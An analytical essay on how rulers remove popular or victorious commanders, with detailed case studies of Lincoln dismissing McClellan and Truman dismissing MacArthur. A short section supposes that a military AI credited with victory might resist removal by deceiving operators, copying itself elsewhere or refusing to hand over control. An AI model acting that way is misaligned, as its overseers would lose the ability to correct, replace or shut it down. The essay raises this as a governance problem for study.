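# Removing successful or popular commanders during and after wars, and what the record implies for an AI credited with winning

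## Why a winning commander is hard to remove

Political leaders choose the people who command their armed forces, and in most states the law lets them take the command back. Victory makes that harder. A general who has beaten the enemy has public admirers, soldiers who trust him, and often a reputation as the only person who could have won. Since antiquity, some rulers have dismissed the winner, some have given him honours and kept him away from troops, some have killed him, and some have lost their thrones to him. The best-known modern cases are Abraham Lincoln's dismissal of George McClellan in 1862, Harry Truman's dismissal of Douglas MacArthur in 1951 and British voters' rejection of Winston Churchill in 1945. Armed forces now use AI systems to help plan operations and pick targets, and a government may one day face the same problem if it wants to take authority back from a system that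 its public believes won the war.

### What victory gives a commander

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, explained in the early sixteenth century why princes distrust victorious captains. In *Whether a people or a prince is the more ungrateful*, he argued that a captain who conquers for his prince also enriches his soldiers, and so gains credit with them, the enemy and the prince's subjects. He thought no prince could be wholly happy about that. The victory itself makes the prince suspicious, and an arrogant word from the captain then makes the suspicion worse.

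The trouble for the prince is that whatever makes the captain a threat also protects him from dismissal. Popularity is the plainest example. When Agricola, the Roman governor of Britain, won a great battle in the north of the island, the emperor Domitian heard the news with a glad face and an anxious heart, according to Tacitus, in *Agricola*. Domitian thought it alarming that a subject's name should stand above the emperor's. He had a family reason to think so, as the Dickinson College Commentaries point out: his own father, Vespasian, had risen from an army command to the throne. (Tacitus was Agricola's son-in-law and wrote just after Domitian's assassination, so his reading of the emperor's mind deserves some suspicion of its own.)

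A commander's fame can give him political influence without a coup. CEPA's *Putin's Reward for Military Success Is Disgrace* describes several examples from Russia's recent wars. Ruslan Aushev, who made his name in Afghanistan, became the popular president of Ingushetia and kept his republic out of both Chechen wars. Lev Rokhlin went from Chechnya into parliament, opposed the Kremlin and tried to build a political organisation inside the army. The historian Richard Kohn's *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002) describes a milder American case. It argues that after the Gulf War of 1991 the stature of the country's top officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, grew "out of proportion to his legal or institutional position". Colin Powell, the chairman during that war, later made President Clinton back down over letting gay soldiers serve openly.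 Kohn attributes the chairman's increased stature only partly to the victory, and lists other causes such as general disgust with politicians.

A ruler who faces no elections has more to fear from a commander's loyal troops than from the commander's admirers. The political scientist Jun Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, explains that a commander's hold on subordinates comes partly from the rewards he can hand out, and his hold on fellow generals from sitting in the same meetings. Talmadge, in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, observes that many of the abilities that win conventional wars can also make an army more threatening at home, presumably because units that can coordinate a complicated attack on an enemy could use the same skill to attack a government ministry. Political scientists call this general problem the guardianship dilemma, though McMahon and Slantchev (2015),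 in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute its usual logic.

It is hard to measure how long soldiers' attachment to a commander lasts. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023) reports that French towns whose regiments had served under Philippe Pétain at Verdun in 1916 later, under the regime he led, produced 7 percent more active Nazi collaborators per head. This result is only suggestive. In a 2024 blog post of the same title, the statistician Andrew Gelman relayed historians' objection that the army had thoroughly mixed men from different towns by 1916. He also thought the surviving list of collaborators was too thin to rely on heavily.

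A ruler may also believe that nobody else could do the job. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) models a ruler who cannot directly observe a general's ability, so he infers it from battles and compares the general with possible successors. A win raises the ruler's estimate of the current general but leaves him just as unsure about a successor, so dismissal seems to risk losing the war. Rulers do seem to behave this way when the stakes rise. Saddam Hussein had spent years purging able officers, but he began promoting on merit once he saw that he could lose power if Iran defeated him, and by Sudduth's account his army fought much better in 1987 and 1988.

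Some of these advantages last longer than others. A general stops being indispensable when the war ends, unless another one threatens, and his army goes home or gets a new commander, but his fame may outlast both. A patient ruler can therefore wait. In Tacitus's account, Domitian waited until Agricola's renown and his popularity with the army began to fade. Machiavelli saw that the general, by contrast, had to act quickly. In *How princes and commonwealths may avoid the vice of ingratitude* he advised a victorious captain either to resign at once or to secure himself boldly, by winning over his soldiers, corrupting the chief officers and making friends of neighbouring rulers. He expected hardly anyone to do either, and thought the prince would crush most of them while they hesitated. So a commander is harder to remove after a victory than before it, but he is still not safe.

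### The terms

*Removal* means ending a commander's authority over forces, by dismissal, transfer, election, trial or force. Gonsalvo of Cordova conquered Naples for Ferdinand of Aragon, who then removed him in stages. According to Machiavelli, Ferdinand took away his army, then his fortresses, and then brought him back to Spain. *Sidelining* leaves a commander with rank or honours but no control of forces. Domitian gave Agricola triumphal decorations, a laurelled statue and a hint that he might govern Syria, and Tacitus describes Agricola handing Britain over to a successor, slipping into Rome at night and living quietly. *Victory credit* is the share of a military success that the public, the troops or the elite attribute to a commander or system. It is a matter of opinion, so people can dispute it. Machiavelli's jealous prince, for example, attributes the victory to luck, the enemy's cowardice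 or the other commanders present.

*Civilian control* means that political leaders decide who commands and what the armed forces are for. Kohn calls it "not a fact but a process". Powell, for example, never disputed the president's right to command, yet he often determined what the president could realistically order.

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to seize executive power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of 1991 therefore failed, because it displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Rebellions from outside the state, foreign invasions and legal pressure on a leader to resign do not count as coups.

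A *purge* is the removal of officers or officials because they could threaten the ruler. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission since 2022, though Sudduth notes that his motive for removing the most senior of them, Zhang Youxia, remains unclear. In *Reshuffles or Dismissals* (2026), Baturo and Olar use "purge" only for sudden removals of many people, and point out that a ruler can achieve the same result by dismissing people one at a time.

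*Counterbalancing* means keeping separate armed bodies so that no single commander controls them all. The standard example is a presidential guard that reports to the president rather than to the army's chain of command. Erica De Bruin, interviewed in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, says that coups against rulers who counterbalance fail more often, but that soldiers still attempt them and the rival force itself can provoke an attempt.

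### How command ends, and who has to go along with it

A leader's signature removes nobody unless other people act on it. Who those people are depends on the method.

| How authority ends | What happens | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The leader dismisses the commander and names a successor | The successor, the headquarters staff and the subordinate commanders |
| Transfer or empty promotion | The commander gets a new post, perhaps a grander one, without troops | The commander, who must take it, and the officers left behind |
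| Expiry of a mandate | A fixed term runs out | The commander, who must leave, and whoever could extend the term |
| Election | Voters choose someone else | Election officials, the loser, and forces willing to obey the winner |
| Trial | Investigators bring charges and a court or party body convicts | Investigators, judges and the guards who hold the accused |
| Killing | The ruler's agents kill the commander | The agents, the security service behind them, and troops who do not retaliate |

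Elections can remove only commanders who hold political office. The usual method is dismissal, which can fail, as it did in Pakistan in 1999. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country and least able to react. But the army refused to follow the new chief, Ziauddin Butt, and within 17 hours of the announcement it had taken the key state buildings and arrested both Butt and Sharif (Sudduth 2016, *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*).

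Transfers are easier for everyone, which may be why rulers like them. In 2024 Vladimir Putin moved his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, to the post of Security Council secretary instead of firing him, which Baturo and Olar treat as his normal practice. An expiring mandate is easier still, because the leader doesn't have to act at all, provided that custom favours leaving. Machiavelli claimed that in republican Rome the dictator who gave up his office soonest won the most glory.

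Killing a commander takes more cooperation than it seems to. Sudduth argues that a large violent purge requires a secret police completely under the ruler's control, and a ruler who has one has usually beaten most of his rivals already.

### Seven questions to ask of every case

The circumstances that decide whether a removal works come down to seven conditions. They overlap, and nobody has established how much weight each deserves.

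1. Is there a replacement? Machiavelli thought Rome had little cause to fear any one general because it always had many good ones, each a check on the others.
2. Do the forces obey the office or the person? Butt held the office of army chief in 1999 and could not get the army to follow him.
3. Does the political and military elite back the removal? When Rome turned against Scipio, the conqueror of Hannibal, the senator Cato spoke first, saying that no city was free if its magistrates feared a citizen.
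4. Can the leader separate the commander from the forces? Agricola left his army in Britain. Musharraf was abroad too, but his supporters still held their commands, so distance alone is not enough.
5. Does the commander have a tolerable exit? Kedziora and Stone argue that autocrats cannot credibly promise a fired general a comfortable retirement, because no institution holds them to it. A general who expects prison or death has much more reason to fight his dismissal.
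6. Can the leader bear the political cost? This covers lost votes, protests, resignations and a split party, and it depends heavily on victory credit.
7. How great is the danger from outside? A strong enemy makes a leader reluctant to lose a proven commander. It can also keep an army loyal, McMahon and Slantchev argue, since officers who overthrow the government must then face the enemy themselves.

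### The same problem with an AI system

Suppose an AI system has directed military operations in a war that ended in victory. Most of the public, the troops or the elite credit the system with the victory, and the political leaders now want to take back its authority. Can they? A system that only suggests targets to officers is a different case, because it holds no command and removing it means changing how the officers work.

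An AI credited with winning a war could be hard to remove for two reasons. It might resist, for instance by deceiving its operators, copying itself elsewhere or refusing to hand over control. Even if it did not resist, it might have defenders, such as officers who no longer know how to plan without it, the company that sells it, and voters who think it saved their sons. A popular general usually presents both problems, since he has a will of his own and followers. An AI might present only one, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, a government might not dare to use an off switch even if tests had proved that it works. Unanimous support in parliament would do little to stop a system that evades shutdown.

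So far, no AI has been credited with winning a war. The closest case is the American war with Iran that began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built on Palantir software, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and there was no conclusive victory to credit to anyone. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that such systems mainly generate targets quickly and do not address whether more strikes bring success. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise treats questioning the system's recommendations as the job of human analysts.

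Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of American air force special operations, has already praised a machine-learning tool for its part in the campaign. A commander's praise for a useful tool is much less credit than a public belief that the tool won the war.

### What the evidence can show

There is no direct example to study, so the answer has to come from several kinds of indirect evidence, all incomplete. Case histories show the order of events and who obeyed whom, but there are too few of them to establish how often removal works. Polls measure the political damage from a dismissal on a given date, but not what a division commander would do, and hardly any exist from before the 1930s. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether real rulers or generals fit them. Cross-national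 statistics come closest to giving frequencies, but the existing datasets mostly cover autocracies, and they record dismissals and coups, not whether the officer had just won a war. Baturo and Olar acknowledge that their findings, which rest on observational data, cannot prove causation. Experiments with AI systems can test whether a model resists replacement in a staged setting, and withdrawals of real products show how attached users become, but neither involves an army that has come to depend on the system in war.

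The histories carry a further problem, which is how they became famous. Writers remember Lincoln, Truman and Churchill's voters because the removal happened and the constitution survived. Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed what this kind of choice does. She took three admired studies in comparative politics and tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome. In each instance the conclusions changed. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, add that the bias should worry even a scholar who wants to explain only the cases at hand, and that disputes about it often turn on what the right comparison is. For removal, the right comparison is every commander with victory credit whom a leader wanted gone, including those who refused to go. (The famous three are imperfect members even of that group: McClellan's credit was partial,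 MacArthur fell during a stalemate, and Churchill was a head of government.)

Leaders' choices about when to remove rivals also bias the record. Sudduth's study of 438 authoritarian leaders found that they tend to eliminate rivals when a coup is least likely to succeed, which makes removal relatively safe. A list of dismissals will therefore make dismissal look easier than it is, because it omits rulers who judged a victorious general too strong to remove and left him in place.

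## Lincoln's removal of McClellan, 1862

For much of 1862 Abraham Lincoln behaved like other leaders who kept a general because dismissing him looked too dangerous. The general was George McClellan, who commanded the Army of the Potomac, the Union's main army in the eastern theatre of the American Civil War. He was 35, a Democrat serving a Republican president, and very popular with his soldiers. Lincoln reduced his authority in March, let most of his troops go to another general in August, put him back in charge in September and dismissed him in November. Because the reinstatement and the dismissal were only two months apart and involved the same president and general, we can learn more from comparing them than from studying the dismissal alone.

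McClellan's fame began with small victories in western Virginia in the summer of 1861. *Abraham Lincoln and George B. McClellan*, from Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, quotes the historian Richard Striner, who gives McClellan's subordinates part of the credit. But the Union had just lost the first Battle of Bull Run and badly wanted a hero, and the newspapers called McClellan the "Young Napoleon". He turned demoralised recruits into a disciplined army, and by the end of the year he was general-in-chief of the Union's armies.

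### Demotion and recall

Lincoln removed McClellan as general-in-chief on 11 March 1862. Several cabinet members complained about McClellan that day, and the attorney general, Edward Bates, wrote that he was "fumbling and plunging in confusion", according to Civil War Months' *McClellan Removed as General-in-Chief* (2022). Lincoln was gentler in the order itself, writing that because McClellan had "personally taken the field", he would command only the Department of the Potomac "until otherwise ordered" (American Presidency Project, *Executive Order—President's Special War Order No. 3*). McClellan therefore kept the army that loved him and lost authority only over distant armies that barely knew him. He later said that he learned of the change from the newspapers.

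That spring he shipped this army to the Virginia coast to attack Richmond, the Confederate capital, from the east. American Heritage's *Lincoln Fires McClellan—But Isn't Rid of Him* (2007) recounts that at Yorktown he had 58,000 men against 11,000 but declined to attack at once. Robert E. Lee then drove him back to Harrison's Landing on the James River. When Lincoln visited him there in July, McClellan handed him a letter that advised him on the whole conduct of the war and warned against the "forcible abolition of slavery". Curtis's *McClellan's Last Service to the Republic* prints the letter and reports that Lincoln read it, said "All right" and put it in his pocket.

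By the end of the month McClellan knew that the government had pressed his command on his friend Ambrose Burnside, who declined it. McClellan wrote to a political ally that only "fear of the effect upon my men", and perhaps public opinion, had saved him (Mr. Lincoln and New York, *Slow & steady wins the race*). McClellan was not a modest witness, but *The Dismissal of General McClellan* (Drake, 1994), a US Air Force colonel's study of why Lincoln took so long to remove him, also includes fear of an insurrection among the reasons, along with the lack of a successor and Lincoln's forgiving temper.

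The government sidelined McClellan by transferring his soldiers rather than dismissing him. It withdrew his army from the James and sent much of it to General John Pope. An order from the end of August, printed in History of War's *Official Records of the Rebellion*, left McClellan only the part of his army "that has not been sent forward to General Pope's command". This might have ended his career if Pope had won, but Pope lost the second Battle of Bull Run and his troops retreated to Washington.

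On 2 September Lincoln put McClellan in charge of the capital's defences. The *Diary of Gideon Welles*, kept by the navy secretary, describes the cabinet meeting. Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, broke the news in a voice "trembling with excitement". Salmon Chase, the treasury secretary, predicted a national calamity. Lincoln answered that McClellan had the "slows" and was useless for an advance, but that nobody organised better and no other officer had as much of the army's confidence. Welles disliked the decision, but a few days later he conceded that McClellan could "gather the army together better than any other man".

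When Lee invaded Maryland, Henry Halleck, now general-in-chief, asked Burnside to lead the army against him, and Burnside refused again. Lincoln told some of his cabinet on 12 September that this had left Halleck with no alternative to McClellan. Welles recorded him adding that McClellan "can't strike a blow". Other rulers have taken back a distrusted general because an enemy was close, as Emperor Ferdinand II did with Wallenstein in the Thirty Years' War.

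### Antietam and the wait for the elections

McClellan fought Lee at Antietam Creek on 17 September, after a lucky find had given him a copy of Lee's orders. It was the bloodiest day of the war and roughly a tactical draw. The Union could call it a victory because Lee retreated, but Lee's army got safely back to Virginia and McClellan did not follow. Within days Lincoln announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory. McClellan disliked the policy, and on 7 October he reminded his troops in a general order that the remedy for political errors lay at the polls.

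After meeting Lincoln in October, McClellan told his wife that the president had called him the best general in the country. According to a 2006 HistoryNet article, however, Lincoln warned him that he would be "a ruined man" unless he moved fast. On 6 October Lincoln ordered him to cross the Potomac. A week later he wrote that McClellan had the shorter road to Richmond, the chord of a circle to the enemy's arc, but ended by saying that the letter was "in no sense an order". McClellan asked for horses, clothing and shoes. Some of these shortages were real, but he did not begin crossing until 26 October. Segal (2013) quotes the historian James McPherson's comparison that the army took six days to cross a river that Lee's men had crossed in one night.

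Lincoln later told his secretary John Hay that he had set a private test and would remove McClellan if the general let Lee's army get between him and Richmond. By early November, a Confederate corps under James Longstreet blocked McClellan's way there.

The midterm elections also affected the date. The historian George Rable, in Civil War Monitor's *Little Mac's Big Fall*, cites reports that Lincoln was afraid to act before them, although Stanton thought a dismissal would do no harm. New York elected a Democratic governor on 4 November, and Lincoln signed the order on the 5th. Waiting may not have helped him. The *Chicago Tribune*, a Republican paper, blamed the party's losses mainly on McClellan and asked why Lincoln had not removed him long before. Francis Preston Blair, an old political ally, came to the White House on the 6th to plead for the general. Lincoln compared McClellan to "an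 auger too dull to take hold" and said he was tired of drilling with it.

### The Buckingham mission

*Executive Order—Relieving General G. B. McClellan and Making Other Changes* replaced McClellan with Burnside and also removed Fitz John Porter from his corps, giving it to Joseph Hooker. Porter was McClellan's most devoted supporter among the senior generals. He was also accused of disobeying Pope at Second Bull Run, which gave the government a separate reason to relieve him. No surviving explanation shows whether it also wanted to break up McClellan's circle. Lincoln let Halleck decide when to issue the order. *McClellan's Own Story* reproduces the two papers McClellan received, which mention only him and Burnside.

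Stanton doubted McClellan's loyalty and feared that he would refuse to give up command. He sent the orders with Brigadier General Catharinus Buckingham of the War Department so that they would arrive with the president's full authority. Buckingham explained this in an 1875 letter to the *Chicago Tribune*, which Catherine Whittenburg quotes in a 2013 article for HistoryNet. Stanton also worried that McClellan might read of his dismissal in the press and organise his supporters, according to Civil War Months' *Lincoln Removes McClellan*.

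On 7 November Buckingham took a special train to Salem, Virginia, and rode about 15 miles through a snowstorm to Burnside's camp. Stanton had told him to go there first, because dismissing McClellan without a successor would have left the army leaderless in front of the enemy. Burnside refused the command, as he had twice before, saying that he was not fit for it and owed McClellan too much. Buckingham replied that McClellan would be removed whatever Burnside did, and that the command would otherwise go to Hooker, whom Burnside detested. It took nearly two hours to persuade him. They went back through the snow to the train and reached McClellan's tent at about 11 p.m. McClellan read the papers, smiling by his own account, and said, "Well, Burnside, I turn the command over to you."

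The secrecy had not really worked. McClellan heard during the day that a War Department general had passed close to his camp on the way to Burnside's, and he wrote in his memoirs that he guessed why. His letter to his wife that night says he was "much surprised", so he may have exaggerated his foresight in the memoirs. Either way, Stanton's precautions did not physically prevent him from gathering his friends.

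The government's precautions against a mutiny had a larger gap after the handover. The government ordered McClellan to Trenton, New Jersey, but Burnside begged him to stay a few days and explain where everything was. He stayed until 11 November, so the government in effect left him among his admirers for most of four days, during which he held a farewell review of the troops.

### How serious was the talk of mutiny?

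Many soldiers were furious. Captain Francis Donaldson wrote that he sat down and cried, and that if McClellan had turned the army against Washington "all would have followed". A soldier from Maine wrote home that officers were threatening to resign and men were saying they would fight under nobody else. Thomas Meagher, who led the Irish Brigade, turned down so many resignations that he issued an order condemning them. General John Gibbon remembered men shouting "Send him back" at the review, and claimed that one general had called out to McClellan to lead them to Washington. At the railway depot, a crowd uncoupled McClellan's carriage and rolled it back.

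Other letters are much calmer. General Nathaniel McLean told his wife he had heard of troops throwing down their arms, but that someone had since contradicted the rumour. He thought the army was deeply indignant about an apparent injustice, but no more than that, and that Burnside was its most popular general after McClellan (*Nathaniel C. McLean to Mary L. McLean, 11 November 1862*). General John Reynolds wrote at the end of November that the change had caused "less feeling than I feared". Alfred Castleman, an army surgeon, thought the grief was worst among officers who had been counting on McClellan for promotion. Rable concludes that the talk of mutiny was loud and mostly empty.

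The most alarming descriptions deserve some skepticism, because several come from people who wanted McClellan to get credit for preventing a revolt. McClellan himself wrote that many men wanted him to march on Washington and seize the government, and that he stayed on mainly to calm them. George Ticknor Curtis, who wrote that McClellan could have started a revolt at the depot by lifting a finger, was a partisan of his and says in his preface that McClellan personally supplied every fact in the book that did not come from public sources. Donaldson's letter is harder to dismiss, because he regretted that the march had not happened. But none of these accounts names a regiment that disobeyed Burnside.

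They do agree that a revolt would have needed McClellan, and Stanton had reason to worry about that. In 1861 McClellan had told his wife that he could probably become dictator, and praised himself for not wanting to. In August 1862 he wrote to her about "my coup", after which his enemies would be at his feet. Whittenburg takes this to mean a political triumph, not a military one, which seems right, but the phrase is still unsettling from the commander of the country's largest army.

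McClellan cooperated with his removal. He told his angry young staff officers that they had only to obey orders, and he asked the crowd around his train to stand by Burnside as they had stood by him. He then travelled to Trenton, and when a crowd met him in Philadelphia on the way, he declined to make a speech. His cooperation makes the episode hard to interpret. The army obeyed Burnside, but McClellan had told it to, so it never had to choose between them.

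### Fredericksburg and the election of 1864

Burnside had doubted his own fitness for command, and he was right. On 13 December he sent his men uphill against Lee's entrenched troops at Fredericksburg and suffered more than 12,000 casualties, over twice Lee's losses. Officers loyal to McClellan then undermined Burnside so persistently that he gave Lincoln a list of people to dismiss or transfer. Lincoln instead replaced Burnside with Hooker in January 1863. Calls for McClellan's return continued for months. The government had removed McClellan but left his friends in the army, except for Porter, who faced a court martial.

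The other drawback of removing McClellan became clear in 1864, when the Democrats nominated him for president. Shortly before their convention, Lincoln had speculated that the odds would favour the Democrats if they ran McClellan on a promise to fight the war vigorously, and Burlingame, in *The Wisest Radical of All*, thinks Lincoln was probably right. The convention instead adopted a platform that called the war a failure and demanded an end to the fighting. McClellan implicitly disowned the platform in his letter of acceptance, but it had already driven away Democrats who supported the war. William Sherman's capture of Atlanta a few days after the convention then undercut the claim that the war was a failure.

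Lincoln beat McClellan in 1864 by about 403,000 votes, roughly 55 percent to 45, and by 212 electoral votes to 21. In the states that counted soldiers' ballots separately, he won nearly four in five of them. This result contrasts with the affection soldiers showed at McClellan's farewell review, but it is a poor measure of what they felt in 1862. By 1864 many of his old soldiers were dead or discharged, and many of the soldiers who voted had served in the western armies and never under him. The vote does suggest that affection for a commander may fade within two years, or may not extend to the party he joins.

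### Military failure or politics?

McClellan's supporters immediately said that abolitionists had brought him down. Porter thought the politicians were afraid that McClellan would win the war. Historians still disagree about McClellan. Rable counts Bruce Catton, T. Harry Williams, Stephen Sears and McPherson among his critics, and Warren Hassler, Joseph Harsh and Ethan Rafuse among his defenders.

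Some evidence supports the political explanation. Lincoln waited until after the elections to dismiss McClellan, removed Porter in the same order, and assigned a corps to David Hunter, who never took up the post. In May, Lincoln had overruled Hunter's attempt to free slaves on the southern coast. Sears, though a severe critic of McClellan's generalship, thinks McClellan's open opposition to the government's policies was an unstated reason for the dismissal.

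But Lincoln had known McClellan's views on slavery since July, and he still gave him the army back in September over the protests of Stanton and Chase. Lincoln then gave McClellan seven weeks after Antietam to act. He also chose McClellan's close friend to succeed him, which a president purging conservatives would hardly have done. McClellan's best military defence is that he was about to strike between Lee's two wings, which were in fact separated, and expected a "brilliant victory". Yet on 25 October he had told his wife that he did not expect Lee to fight "nearer than Richmond", which suggests he was not preparing to force a battle.

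McClellan's slowness was probably enough to get him dismissed, and politics then determined when it happened. Lincoln also connected the two. He told Hay that he had begun to fear McClellan was "playing false" and did not want to hurt the enemy. Because McClellan was known to oppose emancipation, his delays could look like a deliberate political choice.

McClellan had not clearly won a major victory, either. His admirers credited him with creating the army, saving Washington and driving Lee out of Maryland, and a speaker in Boston called him the Christian hero who had saved the country. The *New York Times* wrote that he had accomplished "absolutely nothing but successful retreats" and the defence of a capital that he should never have let the enemy threaten. One artilleryman called Antietam a "three-quarters success", which seems about fair. McClellan's troops and Democrats therefore gave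 him much of the credit for victory, but the people who had the power to dismiss him gave him little. Lincoln would have found it much harder to remove a general whom both parties credited with winning the war.

### The seven conditions in September and November

| Condition | September: Lincoln reinstates him | November: Lincoln dismisses him |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement | No. Pope had just lost and Burnside refused | Barely. Burnside accepted under pressure |
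| Obedience to the office | Doubtful. Lincoln thought that no other officer had the army's confidence to the same degree | Yes, but McClellan told the troops to obey |
| Elite backing | Divided. Stanton and Chase wanted him gone; Blair's son Montgomery, the postmaster general, defended him | Mostly. Stanton, Chase and Bates were against him, and the generals disagreed |
| Separation from the forces | Yes. Most of his troops had gone to Pope | Yes, after a delay of four days |
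| A tolerable exit | Yes. He had kept his rank | Yes. He kept his rank, faced no charges and could run for president |
| A bearable political cost | Uncertain. The midterms lay ahead | Yes, with a serious challenge to come in 1864 |
| Low outside danger | No. A beaten army was falling back on the capital | Mostly. Lee was back in Virginia |

In September, Lincoln restored McClellan to command even though McClellan was already separated from most of his troops and two powerful cabinet members wanted him out. By the time Lincoln removed him in November, the immediate danger to Washington had passed, the midterms were over and Burnside had finally agreed to replace him. These changes came too close together to tell which mattered most, though Lincoln explained his September decision by citing the danger and the lack of anyone else to meet it.

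## Truman's removal of MacArthur, 1951

Douglas MacArthur was much more popular than President Harry Truman when Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951. MacArthur was 71, held the five-star rank of General of the Army, and commanded both the occupation of Japan and the American and United Nations forces fighting in Korea. Only a quarter of Americans approved of the dismissal in polls. MacArthur still gave up his commands at once, and within 15 months he had also lost his political influence.

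### From the Pacific war to the Yalu

MacArthur's fame came mostly from the Second World War. He led Allied forces back across the south-west Pacific to the Philippines and accepted Japan's surrender in 1945. He then governed Japan with powers so broad that Walker (1967), in *The Truman-MacArthur Controversy*, calls him its de facto ruler. A 1946 poll mentioned in Klein's *MacArthur vs. Truman* (2016) ranked him as the greatest living American. According to *JCS and National Policy*, an official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman), Truman invited him home twice in the autumn of 1945, the second time in words that sounded much like an order. MacArthur replied both times that Asia was too unstable for him to leave.

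The Korean War added to MacArthur's reputation. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and drove its defenders into a small area around the port of Pusan. In September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invasion collapsed. Averell Harriman, Truman's special assistant, called the landing one of the most brilliant achievements in American military history. Pearlman (2006), in *Truman and MacArthur*, points out that the Army's own figures can be read as showing that the defenders of Pusan had already done the North Koreans far more damage than MacArthur's headquarters realised. Some of the credit for Inchon therefore arguably belonged to them. But Truman's advisers gave it to MacArthur, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told Harriman that there was now no stopping him.

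Truman flew to Wake Island in October to meet MacArthur. Pearlman thinks he went mainly to be photographed with the general, then a popular hero, three weeks before the midterm elections. Truman asked what the chances were that China or the Soviet Union would intervene, and MacArthur answered "very little". In late November a huge Chinese army attacked MacArthur's forces as they approached the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and drove them back into South Korea.

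This defeat hardly affected MacArthur's popularity at home. Truman later wrote that he should have dismissed him then, but had not wanted to seem to punish him for a failed offensive. Pearlman finds a stronger reason in Truman's statement to the National Security Council on 28 November 1950 that the government could not let its commander lose face before the enemy. The defeat therefore protected MacArthur for a while, as a military disaster had protected McClellan in September 1862.

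General Matthew Ridgway, who would succeed MacArthur, took over the Eighth Army, the main ground force in Korea, and by late March had fought his way back to roughly the pre-war border. Washington increasingly relied on Ridgway to run the war. Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoirs a feeling that MacArthur had been "kicked upstairs" and was mainly "a prima donna figurehead who had to be tolerated". So the government had partly sidelined MacArthur months before it dismissed him, and the latest successes in Korea were Ridgway's.

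### MacArthur's public dissent

MacArthur wanted to bomb bases in China, blockade its coast and use the Chinese Nationalist troops of Chiang Kai-shek, who had retreated to Formosa (now Taiwan). Truman wanted to confine the war to Korea, because he feared Soviet intervention and thought Europe mattered more. MacArthur constantly argued with his government in private, which a commander may do, but he got into trouble for arguing in public.

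In August 1950 MacArthur attacked "appeasement and defeatism in the Pacific" in a statement to a veterans' organisation. Truman ordered him to withdraw it and discussed with the secretary of defence whether to dismiss him, but went no further. After the Chinese attack, MacArthur told a magazine that the ban on striking beyond the Yalu was an enormous handicap "without precedent in military history". Truman responded on 5 December with a directive requiring officials to clear public statements on foreign or military policy. He meant it for MacArthur but addressed it to the whole executive branch. The Pentagon sent it on to commanders, and two days later added that it did not intend to prohibit speeches "on suitable occasions". The directive is usually called a "gag order", which Pearlman thinks is too strong.

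MacArthur made more statements without clearance in February and early March. On 20 March the Joint Chiefs told him that Truman was about to announce that the United Nations was ready to discuss a settlement. Four days later MacArthur published a statement warning China that a wider war would bring it "the risk of imminent military collapse". Truman had to drop his announcement. Even then, he only had the chiefs remind MacArthur of the December directive.

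MacArthur's final provocation was a letter he wrote on 20 March to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives. He agreed with Martin's call for Chiang's army to open a second front in China and added that "there is no substitute for victory". Martin read the letter out in the House on 5 April, in a speech accusing the administration of sacrificing American soldiers in a war it was not trying to win. The Army's official history, reproduced as Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, describes the letter as relatively mild, with nothing new in it. MacArthur said afterwards that he could barely remember it.

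Pearlman argues that Truman tolerated the March statement but not the letter because MacArthur had now sided openly with the opposition. Truman had grown up admiring Hannibal and Robert E. Lee, who he believed had lost their wars because of "crazy politicians", and he did not want to be one of those politicians. Once MacArthur looked like a politician too, Truman could compare himself to Lincoln. On the day of the dismissal, he told his staff that MacArthur, like McClellan, had worked with the minority party to undercut the government in wartime. This explanation is a guess about Truman's psychology, but it fits his diary, which calls the letter "another political bomb". Truman later said that the March statement had decided him. Pearlman calls that a myth, but according to the Joint Chiefs' history, Truman was already telling his advisers so on 9 April.

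### Five days in April

On 6 April, Truman wrote, "This looks like the last straw," in the diary transcribed by the Truman Library (1951). He added that he had concluded that MacArthur must go, but had not told his advisers. On 7 April, he wrote that Acheson, Harriman, Bradley and George Marshall, now secretary of defence, unanimously advised removing MacArthur. He also recorded directing that the order be issued.

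The Joint Chiefs' history shows Truman's advisers reaching agreement more slowly than his diary suggests. Harriman wanted MacArthur out immediately and said that Truman should have dismissed him two years earlier. Acheson also wanted him removed but worried about how to do it. Marshall feared that Congress would retaliate against the military budget, and asked for time. Bradley advised against an immediate dismissal. On 7 April all four recommended waiting until after the weekend, and Marshall and Bradley still had not recommended dismissal. According to the Army's history, which relies here on Truman's memoirs, Marshall came to support dismissal that morning after rereading two years of messages from Tokyo. Truman probably recorded an agreement that he expected but did not yet have. His diary is good evidence of his own decision, but weaker evidence of what the two generals had told him.

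It matters which version is right, because the delay was useful. Acheson warned Truman that the dismissal would cause "the biggest fight of your administration", and thought Truman could survive it only with the unshakable support of all his civilian and military advisers. Acheson therefore wanted the chiefs to reach their own conclusion without knowing Truman's. He also talked Marshall out of calling MacArthur home for consultations, which he considered the "road to disaster". MacArthur would have arrived in Washington as a hero who still held all his commands, and Truman might then have been unable to take them away.

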